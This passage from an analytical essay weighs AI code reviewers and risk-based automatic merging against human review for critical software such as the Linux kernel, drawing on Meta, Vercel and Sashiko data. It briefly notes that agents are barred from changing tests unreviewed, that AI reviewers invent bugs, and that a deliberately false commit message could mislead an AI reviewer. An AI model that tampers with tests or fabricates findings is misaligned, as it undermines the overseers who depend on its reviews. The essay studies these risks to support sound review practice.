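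Both sides can use this case. It shows the harm of a lower standard, since the project lost somebody who could have taught newcomers. It also shows that requiring people to read everything can drive away the experts the rule depends on, who then stop passing on what they know. But a project can reduce its reviewers' workload and still have people decide what to merge, by using an AI reviewer to reject poor patches before any maintainer sees them.

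### Other ways to keep the knowledge

Supporters of automatic merging can reply that an engineer called out at night no longer has to remember how a component works, because an AI model can read the code and its history in minutes and answer questions about both. This is a serious answer to Naur, who compared experts only with static documents. The second group in the compiler case had the relevant pages but didn't see that they applied, and an AI model given those pages might have pointed this out.

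Engineers who rely on explanations on demand must still judge whether those explanations are right, which is hard for someone who has never studied the component. If a cloud platform fails, the AI service they need to explain it may fail too, particularly if it runs on the same platform. Bainbridge raised this problem about computer displays, which operators came to depend on and which might fail in an emergency. Operators of critical infrastructure would need a model on separate equipment, or people who can manage without one.

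People can also read changes after the merge, as they do with some changes at Meta. They can still learn from the code then, and Sadowski and colleagues found that Google engineers used the review tool to look back at changes long after approving them. Reading after the merge removes the wait but takes reviewers just as long, so it helps a team whose problem is delay more than one whose reviewers are overloaded. It is also easy to neglect, because no colleague is waiting for the review. By then the author may have moved on to other work, which matters because much of the review discussion at Microsoft consisted of reviewers asking authors to explain their changes.

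Another proposal is for people to review specifications, the descriptions of what a program should do, and leave the code to machines. This would preserve much of what Naur meant by a theory, including knowledge of what the program is for and which real activities it serves. It would help less with finding faults. A fault is by definition a place where the code differs from what was intended, and the programmers who diagnosed the industrial monitoring system worked from the code itself.

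AI review may even leave a project better documented. To get useful results from an AI reviewer, maintainers write instructions listing the mistakes to look for in each part of the code. Those instructions record rules that experts knew but had not written down, such as which operations a memory barrier works with, and newcomers can read them too. Even an incomplete list would help the many newcomers who currently have none, although Naur would object, probably rightly, that no list of rules captures the whole of an expert's understanding.

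Reviewers also learn less from the existing practice than its defenders sometimes imply. Those who skim a change before approving it learn little about it, so they would miss little understanding if a pipeline approved it instead.

Adams and colleagues at Meta judge the trade-off "currently favorable" for the company's own pipeline, because the changes that RADAR handles differ in kind from those that people usually review. They refer to a network analysis but report none of its results, so outsiders can't check this judgment. The judgment is plausible, since RADAR's AI reviewer looks for changes such as deleted dead code, tidied imports and extra logging, from which an experienced engineer would learn little.

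Adams and colleagues also warn that the balance may shift as automation covers more changes, and Meta has already relaxed one of its risk limits from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half. The pipeline depends, too, on knowledge that people gained earlier. Before verifying a human-written change, it checks that the author has a suitable role and belongs to a group that responds to failures. Adams and colleagues explain that such rules select engineers with "established context and accountability". Many of those engineers presumably gained that context partly through review. If later recruits review much less, the same rules may admit authors who know the code less well.

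### Measuring the loss

A trial that sends a random half of eligible changes to human reviewers would almost completely miss any knowledge that engineers lose when review ends. An engineer who reads half the changes to a component still learns how it works, and that knowledge benefits both the reviewed and unreviewed changes. As with review's effect on authors' care, a company could detect this loss only by ending review for whole teams or components, but here it would compare the engineers rather than the changes.

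A trial of how ending review affects understanding would also have to run for several years. Suppose that 12 engineers can explain a bank's payment ledger, that a quarter of them leave each year, and that review brings three newcomers a year up to their level. The number stays at 12. If the bank ends review and only one newcomer a year reaches that level by other means, ten people can explain the ledger after one year and about six after five, and the number eventually settles at four. A one-year trial would detect only a quarter of the total fall, and the bank might attribute it to ordinary turnover.

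The simplest measure is the number of people who have recently edited or reviewed each component's files, which any review tool already records. This number would fall soon after review ended, so it gives an early warning, but it measures exposure rather than understanding. A better test would assess Naur's three abilities. An assessor who knows the component could ask engineers what a given part is for, why it has its present form and where they would add a particular new feature, then count how many give sound answers.

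Repair time is closer to what operators care about. Real incidents are too rare to reveal a gradual change in it, so a team would do better to plant known faults in a copy of the system and measure how long its engineers take to find and correct them. Comparing drills with and without AI tools would show how much the team depends on those tools during an outage.

The drills have to match in other respects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments done with AI available than in supervised exams without it. The pilot could not show that AI caused the gap, because the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and how much they counted.

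A team could use such figures to set a minimum for each component, such as three people who can explain it and repair it without AI. If a component fell below the minimum, the team would send more of its changes back to human reviewers and choose newcomers to review them.

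## Choosing which changes could merge without a person

Reviewers find little wrong with many routine changes and learn little from reading them, so a team could merge those automatically and have its reviewers read only the rest. Identifying routine changes in advance is difficult, and a dangerous change mistaken for a routine one would reach users without anyone having read it. Meta has published the fullest account of how a company sorts changes by risk. Vercel, which hosts websites, has published a smaller trial with a more useful comparison. Both companies report good results, but both excluded much of the code whose failure would do the most damage.

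### How Meta's pipeline sorts changes

RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, first classifies a change by who or what wrote it, because the later checks depend on that. Adams and colleagues describe four kinds of author. A fixed editing program makes the same mechanical edit in many places, such as replacing an old function with a new one. A similar bulk-editing service uses a language model to write each edit. RACER, Meta's coding agent, follows "runbooks", which are prompts prepared for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. People write the remaining changes.

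| Author of the change | What Meta checks about the author | Usual risk-score limit | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed editing program | Meta has approved the program | None | No |
| Bulk edits by a language model | Meta has vetted the configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER runbook | Record over the past 60 days | Safest 20%, or 50% for runbooks on an approved list | Yes |
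| Person | Job, experience and on-call duty | Safest 5% | Yes |

A runbook must establish a track record before its changes can merge without human review. Over the previous 60 days, its changes must have caused no production incidents, and human reviewers must have rejected few of them. The runbook must also have a low revert rate and enough merged changes to make its record meaningful. If two runbooks make identical edits and one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks that one and lets the other proceed. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive areas. It also bars runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents can't change tests without human review.

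Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Meta introduced the limits to stop one runbook from flooding the merge queue, but they also reduce the damage a faulty runbook can do. If a runbook with a clean record starts to produce bad edits, perhaps because somebody has updated the model behind it, a limit of 10 means the team has at most 10 faulty changes to undo that day. Meta gives the highest limits to the runbooks with the best records, which people also have the least reason to watch.

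Some code needs human review no matter who wrote the change. RADAR excludes open-source code, code that already needs extra reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on the accuracy of companies' financial reports.

Meta next applies a limit on the risk score, expressed as a percentile. P5 admits only the 5% of changes that the model rates least risky, P20 the least risky 20% and P50 the least risky half. Each organisation within Meta can set its own limit. Adams and colleagues describe one organisation whose limit is so loose that automated changes effectively bypass the score, which leaves the decision to the AI reviewer.

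The AI reviewer reads the code and assigns every part of the change to a category. It can approve the change only if it places every part in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a suspected bug, a security weakness or a large structural change, sends the change to a person. The reviewer may approve an edit that alters the program's behavior if it judges the edit correct and low-risk. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with a confidence of 8 later prove harmful, so the number is hard to interpret.

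An approved automated change then waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it. This delay protects the code only if somebody looks at the change before the period ends, and Adams and colleagues don't say how often anyone has objected.

Changes written by people go through two steps. The first is a set of checks, including one that the author has a suitable role or has made more than ten changes in the past year, which is a low bar. If the change passes every check, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. In the second step, RADAR applies stricter criteria, which the paper doesn't specify, and a change that meets them needs no human review. The author can still choose to wait for a reviewer.

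### Why the safety figures are hard to interpret

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, at up to 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes were reverted a third as often as other changes at Meta and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

These figures don't show that human review was unnecessary, because RADAR selects safe changes, which rarely break anything whether or not a colleague reads them. Adams and colleagues don't report how the same kinds of change fare after human review. They acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted during the rollout. Their statistical tests indicate that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tests don't account for how changes were selected.

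Meta has a partial answer. Its specialists examined every incident, and a footnote reports that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is unclear, but it seems to mean that a reviewer would have missed all of them. If so, this is better evidence than the one-fiftieth figure, because it concerns the changes that went wrong. People who know how a failure happened also tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, so the specialists should, if anything, have overcounted the defects a reviewer would have caught. But they worked for Meta, which built the pipeline, and the paper doesn't explain how they decided.

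They probably had few incidents to examine. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two changes in a thousand cause outages at Meta. A fiftieth of that rate would be 4 in 100,000, or about 21 incidents among all the changes RADAR reviewed.

The paper also divides reverts and incidents by the number of changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 it did not merge. If those changes caused no reverts or incidents, the rates per merged change are about 1.6 times higher, and the one-fiftieth figure becomes roughly one thirty-first. But if people later merged many of the changes RADAR didn't merge, the resulting incidents may be counted against RADAR, which would make its rates look too high.

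Adams and colleagues conclude that relaxing one risk limit from P25 to P50 increased automation without making it less safe. Readers can't check either claim from the reported numbers, because Adams and colleagues give an approval rate of 60.31% after the relaxation but none from before it, and their revert and incident rates cover all the reviewed changes together.

The paper reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes, which can't be right as written because a time can't fall by more than 100%. DX's *what are code reviews even for*, a newsletter article, interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or a reduction of roughly 70%, which seems the most likely meaning. The reported 35% fall in median review time doesn't have this problem.

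Meta already randomises reviews, so it could run an experiment to find out what reviewers add. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* describes a five-week trial on 15,794 of the company's riskiest changes. Half received the usual review. Meta assigned the other half an additional expert reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without that reviewer's approval. The second group received about 6% more comments, and the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher, while processing time was only 0.45% longer.

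The trial did not measure incidents, and a lower risk score is a poor substitute. Authors can see the score along with advice on how to reduce it, such as writing a fuller test plan, which doesn't necessarily make the code safer. Still, the trial shows that Meta has the tools to send a random half of RADAR's approved changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes.

### How much danger a risk score removes

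Meta built its risk score to relax code freezes, in which teams stopped merging changes during periods such as the Black Friday sales to avoid outages. Meta (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, the score let teams merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have held back, with minimal effect on its services.

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on past changes, each labelled by whether it had caused an incident. For a new change, the model takes the title, the author's test plan and the edited lines, and predicts a label of 0 or 1. The score is the probability it gives to 1. The team tested the model on 181,052 later changes, with 305 incidents among them.

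Adams and colleagues illustrate the score with a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a team has 100,000 changes, of which 100, or 1 in 1,000, would do harm. The model flags 10,000 changes, including 60 of the harmful ones. The other 90,000 still contain 40 harmful changes, or 1 in 2,250, which is less than half the original rate. If the team merges those 90,000 unread, it merges the 40 harmful changes with them.

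When the best model that Abreu and colleagues tested flagged a tenth of all changes, it caught fewer of the harmful ones than this. The table applies that model's results to the same 100,000 changes.

| Share flagged | Harmful changes caught | Harmful changes left | Risk of an unflagged change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% (illustration) | 60 | 40 in 90,000 | 1 in 2,250 |
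| 10% (measured) | 42 | 58 in 90,000 | about 1 in 1,560 |
| 50% (measured) | 88 or 89 | 11 or 12 in 50,000 | about 1 in 4,350 |

In 2026, Liu and colleagues still wrote that the score caught over 40% of outages when it flagged the top tenth of changes, so the illustration may be optimistic.

A team can therefore make automatic merging safer by flagging more changes, but people will then have more to review. Most of the flagged changes will be harmless. In the illustration, 60 of the 10,000 flagged changes are harmful, so a person who reads them all will see about 166 harmless changes for each harmful one. Bainbridge's warning about people who watch for rare events applies to these reviewers too.

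The measured results also help to explain RADAR's record. At P50, the riskier half of changes contains almost eight times as many harmful ones as the safer half, so the score alone could account for roughly an eightfold gap in incidents. RADAR's gap is fiftyfold. Stricter limits, better models and the AI reviewer may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably arises because Meta gives its automated sources the kinds of job that would rarely cause an incident however they were handled.

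The score also treats a brief fault in one feature the same as a failure of the whole service. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that counting the incidents caught ignores their impact. For critical infrastructure software, that omission can reverse the decision about whether a person should review a change. Suppose that a harmful change costs £10,000 in a photo-sharing app and £10 million in a payment ledger, and that 1 unflagged change in 2,250 is harmful in both. Merging an unflagged change unread then costs the app £4.44 on average and the ledger £4,444. If a review costs £50, the app would lose money on reviews even if the reviewer caught every harmful change, but the ledger would save money if the reviewer caught just over 1% of them.

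### Vercel's simpler pipeline

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model reads each change and labels it high or low risk instead of giving it a score. The pipeline covers the code for Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, dashboards and internal tools. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high risk, and a person must approve them. Changes to appearance, tests or documentation count as low risk, as do restructured code and features that are still switched off. Whatever label the model gives, a change to 100 or more files counts as high risk, and changes to some protected files need a human reviewer.

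Vercel tuned the model to be cautious, but it still labelled about 7% of data-integrity changes and 8% of security changes low risk. The rule on protected files may have stopped some of these from merging without review. At the same error rate, a bank that made 1,000 security changes a year would have about 80 labelled low risk and would have to rely on such rules to catch them.

Vercel introduced the pipeline in stages. For about three weeks, the model labelled changes without affecting how they merged, while engineers corrected its instructions. Vercel then made the labels visible to authors, and after that it began letting low-risk changes merge without a reviewer. The company had decided beforehand to stop if reverts or rollbacks exceeded three times their usual rate.

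The average time from ready-for-review to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. A few changes waited for days and pulled the average up, so the medians were much lower, at 0.5 hours for changes that skipped review and 2.3 hours for changes that people reviewed.

At Vercel, none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review led to a revert, compared with 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. This comparison is fairer than Meta's because both groups were labeled low-risk, but Vercel did not choose at random which changes to review. The reviewed group seems to consist of the 43% of low-risk changes that Vercel says still received a voluntary review, since 513 is 43% of the two groups combined. Authors may have asked for review of the changes they were least sure of. Two reverts are also too few to support a conclusion. If review made no difference, both would fall in the reviewed group by chance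 about 19% of the time.

The same figures give a rough measure of the selection effect. Vercel's revert rate was 1.7% before the trial, when people reviewed every change, and 0.39% for the low-risk changes that people reviewed during the trial. People reviewed both groups, so skipping human review can't explain the difference. Sorting alone seems to have made the low-risk group's revert rate about a quarter of the earlier rate.

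Vercel also traced each rollback to the change behind it and found that none of them came from an automatically approved change. The only rollback that involved an incident came from a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had labelled that change high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

Sorting changes by risk may have improved the reviews that people still did. Reviewers went from handling 13 changes a week to just over 5, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, though the share that Vercel classed as rubber stamps barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. For an operator of critical software, this possible improvement is a better reason to sort changes than merging the low-risk ones faster, if reviewers spend the time they save on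 the high-risk ones.

### Which changes to critical software would qualify

Under these two companies' rules, people would still review most changes to critical infrastructure software. RADAR bans open-source code, which would exclude the Linux kernel, and financially regulated code, which would exclude much of a bank's ledger software. Vercel has people review changes to payments, security and infrastructure code. Neither company has tested its pipeline on anything like a substation controller.

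Open-source projects have begun to adopt the approach anyway. PyTorch (2026), a widely used machine-learning library, announced in May that it would build its own version of RADAR. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that by November the resulting system, GreenLight, let an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's own maintainers. Because RADAR depends on trust in the author, PyTorch's plan limited automatic approval to changes from maintainers who already had approval rights over the files concerned.

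The kernel could adopt the same rule to keep out careless newcomers, but the rule would not protect against an expert's honest mistake. In 2006 a Debian maintainer removed two lines from the distribution's copy of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, because a checking tool had complained about them. One of the lines fed randomness into the generator of secret keys. For more than a year and a half, Debian machines drew each type of key from only about 32,000 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The edit looked like tidying up, and a second reader might not have helped, since nobody had objected when the maintainer raised the idea on OpenSSL's mailing list beforehand.

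Corrections to comments and documentation are the best candidates for automatic merging in the kernel. The compiler ignores comments, so a pipeline can build the program before and after the edit and check that the machine instructions are the same, without relying on a model's opinion of the change.

Other kinds of edit that Meta's AI reviewer treats as safe can be dangerous in critical code:

- **Extra logging.** In the part of the kernel that responds to hardware, writing a message can delay work that must finish within microseconds. In a payment system it can copy card numbers into a file that many employees can read.
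- **Removing unused code.** The kernel runs on many kinds of processor and has thousands of build options, so code that one build never uses may be essential in another.
- **Defensive checks.** A new check may leave a function early while it still holds a lock, which is a marker that makes other parts of the program wait their turn. They then wait forever.

Edits that change behavior can be even smaller. Suppose a kernel array has 16 slots, numbered 0 to 15, and a loop fills them while the slot number is less than 16. If somebody changes "less than" to "less than or equal to", the loop also writes to a slot 16 that doesn't exist, overwriting whatever the kernel stores next to the array. The machine may crash immediately, or weeks later in unrelated code.

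In a payment system, an engineer might shorten the wait for another bank's reply from 30 seconds to 5. A transfer that takes 8 seconds then succeeds at the other bank after the sender has given up and tried again. Unless the system recognises the repeat, the customer pays twice. In a grid controller, one number may set the current at which a circuit breaker opens. A missing zero makes the breaker cut off customers under normal load, while an extra zero keeps it closed during a short circuit, and that error goes unnoticed until a short circuit occurs.

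Many teams store numbers like these as configuration, separately from the code. Configuration changes are a large cause of incidents at Meta too. In 2025 the company said its models for predicting the risk of these changes were less mature than its models for code changes.

The number of lines in a change is a poor guide to its risk. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes several models built to predict which of 2,980 changes at Amazon's Prime Video had caused incidents. A model that used only how much each change added, deleted or modified scored 0.57, where 1 means catching every risky change with no false alarms. A model that used only the structure and complexity of the code scored 0.81. A short edit to a complicated file may therefore deserve more attention than a long edit to a simple one.

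The best overall model at Prime Video caught 79% of risky changes and raised few false alarms. About 1 in 20 changes in the data had caused incidents, and roughly 1 in 90 of the changes the model didn't flag was still risky. At Meta, about 1 in 500 changes causes an outage before any filtering, though the two companies may define incidents differently. The risk that remains after filtering depends on the risk a team starts with, so the same filter can leave one company's changes safe enough to merge unread and another's far too dangerous. Kurup and colleagues propose their model for flagging changes that people should review, not for deciding which changes can skip review.

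The kernel project would also struggle to train such a model. Meta traces each incident to the change that caused it because it runs its own software, whereas the kernel's failures happen on other people's machines and maintainers never hear about many of them. *DRS-OSS* (2025) offers an open-source risk scorer trained on bug-introducing changes from Apache Foundation projects. The training data for such a scorer identifies only the bugs that somebody found and traced, so changes with undiscovered bugs are labelled safe.

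The 60-day record has the same weakness. It works at Meta because millions of people use a merged change soon after its release, which quickly exposes many of its faults. A controller's emergency routine may run only once in several years, so a runbook that damaged it could go even 600 days without a recorded fault. Adams and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to places with less reliable tests or less gradual releases.

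An operator of critical software would do better to sort changes by how much harm a failure could do before considering how likely a failure is. It could list the parts of the program whose failure would be severe or hard to reverse, and keep human review for every change there that can affect the running system. It could also use a risk score in those parts to decide when to add a second reviewer, as Meta did in its trial. A wrong score would then waste some time but wouldn't let a change through unread. Automatic merging could start with comments, documentation and internal tools that have no connection to the live service.

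Automatically merging only changes that don't alter the software's behavior would save reviewers little work, because those changes are also the quickest to read. A kernel maintainer who no longer has to approve spelling corrections saves minutes a day. To save much more, the project would have to merge changes to the kernel's behavior without human review, and the pipeline would have to check whether the new behavior is correct.

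## Whether AI reviewers can replace the human reader

An AI reviewer is the obvious candidate for judging whether a change in a program's behavior is right, and Meta already lets one approve some low-risk changes. The best-documented AI reviewer of critical infrastructure software is Sashiko, which comments on Linux kernel patches but can't merge them. It has found many defects that people missed, but its published figures don't show how many defects it misses that a maintainer would have caught. A project would need to know that before letting maintainers stop reading the changes.

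### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Sashiko gives a language model the patch along with related files and earlier changes, and has the model review it in stages. The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, the project's documentation, lists eleven. In the first seven, the model looks for different kinds of problem:

1. flaws in the patch's purpose or overall design;
2. differences between the code and the author's description of it;
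3. logic errors, including errors on the paths that handle failures;
4. memory that the program never releases, or uses after releasing it;
5. mistakes with locks and timing when several processors run the code;
6. security weaknesses;
7. incorrect handling of hardware.

In the other four stages, the model merges duplicate concerns, drops those that the code contradicts, checks the rest and estimates their severity, and writes an email in the usual style of kernel reviews. When a patch belongs to a series, Sashiko also checks concerns against the final state of the series. For example, the second patch of nine might reserve memory, and the fifth might add the code that releases it. A reviewer who saw only the second patch would report a leak that the finished series doesn't have.

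Each stage relies on prompts, and the main parts of the kernel, called subsystems, can have their own prompts stating the unwritten rules their code depends on. Gushchin recommends short lists of concepts that are hard to grasp from the code, and warns that long documentation may do harm. Chris Mason, the kernel developer who wrote the first set of prompts, told the mailing list in April 2026 that AI had generated most of the subsystem prompts. A false rule in one of them may therefore come from the same kind of model that later relies on it.

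It is unclear how much Sashiko's elaborate procedure contributes to its results. Gushchin attributes its improvement to better models as well as better prompts and stages. But Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that the simplest methods worked best in a test of four ways to find logic bugs (places where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave). That test used historical bugs rather than incoming patches, so it doesn't show that Sashiko could drop its stages.

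A language model can also give different answers to the same question, which is a reason to run a review more than once. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, described a setup that runs several leading models on each patch to filter out invented findings.

### What the detection figures measure

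When kernel developers repair a bug, they usually add a line beginning "Fixes:" naming the change that introduced it. Gushchin used these lines to collect 1,000 recent, unfiltered bugs and measured how many Sashiko could find. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model it found 53%, up from a little over 30% a couple of months earlier. Newer models would probably do better. Some of the bugs, such as performance problems, are almost impossible to spot by reading code, so no reviewer could reach 100%.

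Human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs, so the documentation concludes that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above human level. A test containing only bugs that people missed can't support that comparison. People would score 100% on an opposite test, built from bugs that maintainers caught on the mailing list before the merge, and Sashiko's score on it is unknown. The bugs in that second test are the ones that would start getting through if maintainers stopped reading patches.

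The 1,000 bugs also exclude any that nobody has found yet, so the test is weak evidence that the model can find the latent defects that matter most in a kernel. And if the model's training data included some of the repairs, its score is too high.

In about 1,500 email threads, roughly 85% of Sashiko's findings were true, 10% were false, and about 5% were in neither group. For the most severe findings, accuracy was near 97%. These figures depend on who judged the findings, because a patch's author may accept a harmless suggestion just to get the patch merged, or wrongly dismiss a real defect.

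An AI reviewer can have high accuracy, meaning that most of its findings are true, and still miss most defects. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 100 defects. One reviewer reports 60 findings, of which 51 are true, so its accuracy is 85% and it misses 49 defects. Another reports only 10 findings, all true, so its accuracy is 100% but it misses 90 defects.

Accuracy matters most to people who have to respond to the findings. When a pipeline merges every change in which the AI reviewer reports nothing, its safety depends on how many defects the reviewer misses. If 100 of the 1,000 changes have one defect each, and the reviewer finds 53 of them with no false alarms, the pipeline merges 947 changes, 47 of which are defective. The risk per merged change falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 20, which is useful but far less protection than an accuracy of 97% seems to suggest.

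Raising accuracy by suppressing false alarms can make a pipeline without human review worse, because real bugs may be suppressed too. In a reply to Stoakes, Gushchin said that Mason's original prompts missed real issues because they strongly favoured avoiding false alarms, but gave no firm data on how many. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Maintainers who see only those 99 are spared a lot of noise, but they can't tell how many real bugs were filtered out.

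### Where the reviews go wrong

According to its documentation, Sashiko may find a bug in one run and miss it in the next, which makes the 53% harder to interpret. If Sashiko has about an even chance of finding each bug on each run, three runs would find nearly 90% of them. If it always finds the same half or so and misses the rest, more runs would add only cost and false alarms. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and a team could estimate it by running Sashiko on the same 1,000 bugs several times.

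Sashiko reviews large patches less well than small ones, and judging by the Chromium OS study, so do people. An AI reviewer with this weakness is least helpful on large patches, which are the ones maintainers most need help with.

An inaccurate commit message, the description attached to a patch, can also mislead Sashiko. If the author writes that every caller already holds a certain lock when one doesn't, the model may drop a correct concern about locking. Authors who make an honest mistake often describe the code as they believe it works, so their defective patches tend to come with wrong descriptions. An attacker could write such a description on purpose.

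AI reviewers annoy maintainers most when they make things up. Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, describes Sashiko confidently reporting bugs that rest on hardware details that don't exist. These reports are plausible enough that maintainers have to spend time disproving them. Tabba, a Google engineer who wrote the guides for KVM (the kernel's system for running virtual machines) and for 64-bit Arm processors, attributes the errors to guides that leave out details, which the model then guesses. Tabba's own guides help catch real bugs, but one claim in them was wrong from the start and another became wrong when the code changed.

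Tabba proposes that every guide have a named owner, cite a source for each claim and tie each rule to a real patch with a known verdict, so that developers can retest the rule. Even then, there would still be no mechanical check that a model with a correct guide will reach the right verdict.

Tabba thinks an invented bug does more harm than a missed one. That may be true when the harm is a maintainer's lost time, but it is hardly true when the missed bug stops a payment network. In a pipeline without people, an invented bug could also lead an AI author to damage correct code by trying to repair it.

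### The argument between Morton and Stoakes

Two days after Sashiko was announced, the kernel's memory-management developers began to argue about how much authority it should have. Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory*, posted nine patches to simplify an over-complicated function. Andrew Morton, who merges patches for that subsystem, complained that Sashiko was raising possible problems half a day after he merged work like this. He decided to wait for Sashiko's review in future, and not to merge a series "unless all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted".

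Stoakes had called Sashiko "definitely very useful" in an earlier reply to Gushchin and planned to fix bugs it had found in one of Stoakes's own series, but objected to making authors answer every finding. In Stoakes's experience, only about half of the findings were right, and some of the others were wildly irrelevant. Sashiko can produce findings almost without limit, but maintainers who were already overloaded would have to spend time on each one. Stoakes had just worked a 13-hour day revising three series. Sashiko couldn't apply two of them to its copy of the code, although they applied to the subsystem's own copy, and under Morton's rule that failure alone would have held them up.

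Pedro Falcato, another kernel developer, found it almost insulting that the memory-management subsystem did not require reviews from its own experts but would now require one from an AI. Morton disputed the premise, saying that very little unreviewed memory-management code reaches the kernel, apart from a few special cases. His main reply was that the first rule is not to add bugs. He thought a 50% hit rate was high enough to justify checking the AI's findings, and that merging less code would be worthwhile if it had fewer bugs.

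Both had a reasonable case, because they were considering different burdens. If half of the findings are real, an author checks two to find one bug, which is much less work than repairing the bug on machines around the world. But the benefit goes to those machines' operators, while the checking falls to a small group of volunteers and employees whom the project can't easily replace. Gushchin suggested requiring answers only to critical and high-severity findings. The later accuracy figures make that compromise look better, since the most severe findings are the ones that are almost always true.

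Some of the disagreement was about what to count. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) recounts that Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%, and Stoakes pointed out that this was the share of reviews that found a real bug, not the share of comments that were right. If ten reviews contain five comments each, and six of the reviews have one comment that identifies a real bug, the hit rate is 60% per review and 12% per comment.

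bexelbie, who works on Linux at Microsoft, sorted 466 findings from the memory-management list by subject. About 72% concerned the patch itself and 12% its interaction with existing code, which a human reviewer often finds hardest to check. Another 9% concerned older bugs that the patch had not introduced. These older bugs were concentrated in a fifth of the reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average, so some authors received a good deal of work that wasn't theirs. The analysis used patterns of words and did not test whether any finding was correct.

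Some of the older bugs were real. In May 2026, Kiryl Shutsemau, a developer at Meta, posted fixes for six of them in a thread that Stoakes later joined. Sashiko had flagged all six while reviewing a different patch series.

The two sides still disagreed about accuracy that month. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, estimated that 80–90% of AI review findings were false, while fellow maintainer Guenter Roeck replied that 80–90% of those Roeck had seen were true. Both figures were rough impressions, and they may reflect experience with different parts of the kernel, since some subsystems have much better prompts than others. If so, an average over the whole kernel is a poor guide to whether an AI reviewer is good enough for a particular subsystem.

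In July, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what it includes, backed the use of AI tools, writing that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" (quoted in Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*).

Even Morton's rule would only have let Sashiko delay a patch, and a person would still have decided whether to merge it. A reviewer that misses half of all defects can be well worth having if it can only delay changes, because every defect it finds is a gain. If it can also approve them, the defects it misses go into the kernel.

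### When the writer and the reviewer miss the same things

Kernel developers increasingly use AI to write patches as well as to review them. In *AI in Linux*, DeVault (2026) counted just over 1,200 merged changes between September 2025 and July 2026 that carried a tag disclosing the use of tools, mostly language models. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports many AI-assisted fixes in a test version of the kernel in November 2026. In October the maintainers decided to stop requiring the tag, so researchers will find it harder to compare how well Sashiko reviews AI-written and human-written patches.

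If similar models write and review a change, the reviewer may share the misunderstanding that caused a defect and therefore miss it. Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Designers of safety systems had hoped to run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take the majority result. If the versions failed independently, two would rarely be wrong at once.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. The individual versions were very reliable,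 and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases two or more versions failed together, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent. Several programmers had made equivalent mistakes at the same difficult points.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text and code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also made similar errors across companies. The 60% figure can't be applied to defects in code review because it comes from exam questions,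 but it is a reason not to assume that AI reviewers' errors are independent.

Assuming that two AI reviewers miss defects independently can greatly understate how many defects get past both. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Now suppose that 30% of all defects are invisible to both. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, so each must also miss 10 of the remaining 70 percentage points, or one in seven of the visible defects. If these remaining misses are independent, both reviewers miss 30% + 70% × 1/7 × 1/7, or about 31% of all defects.

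The table extends the example to a third AI reviewer and to a person who misses 70% of defects, including 70% of the defects that the AI reviewers cannot detect.

| Reviewers | Missed if all misses are independent | Missed if 30% of defects are invisible to AI |
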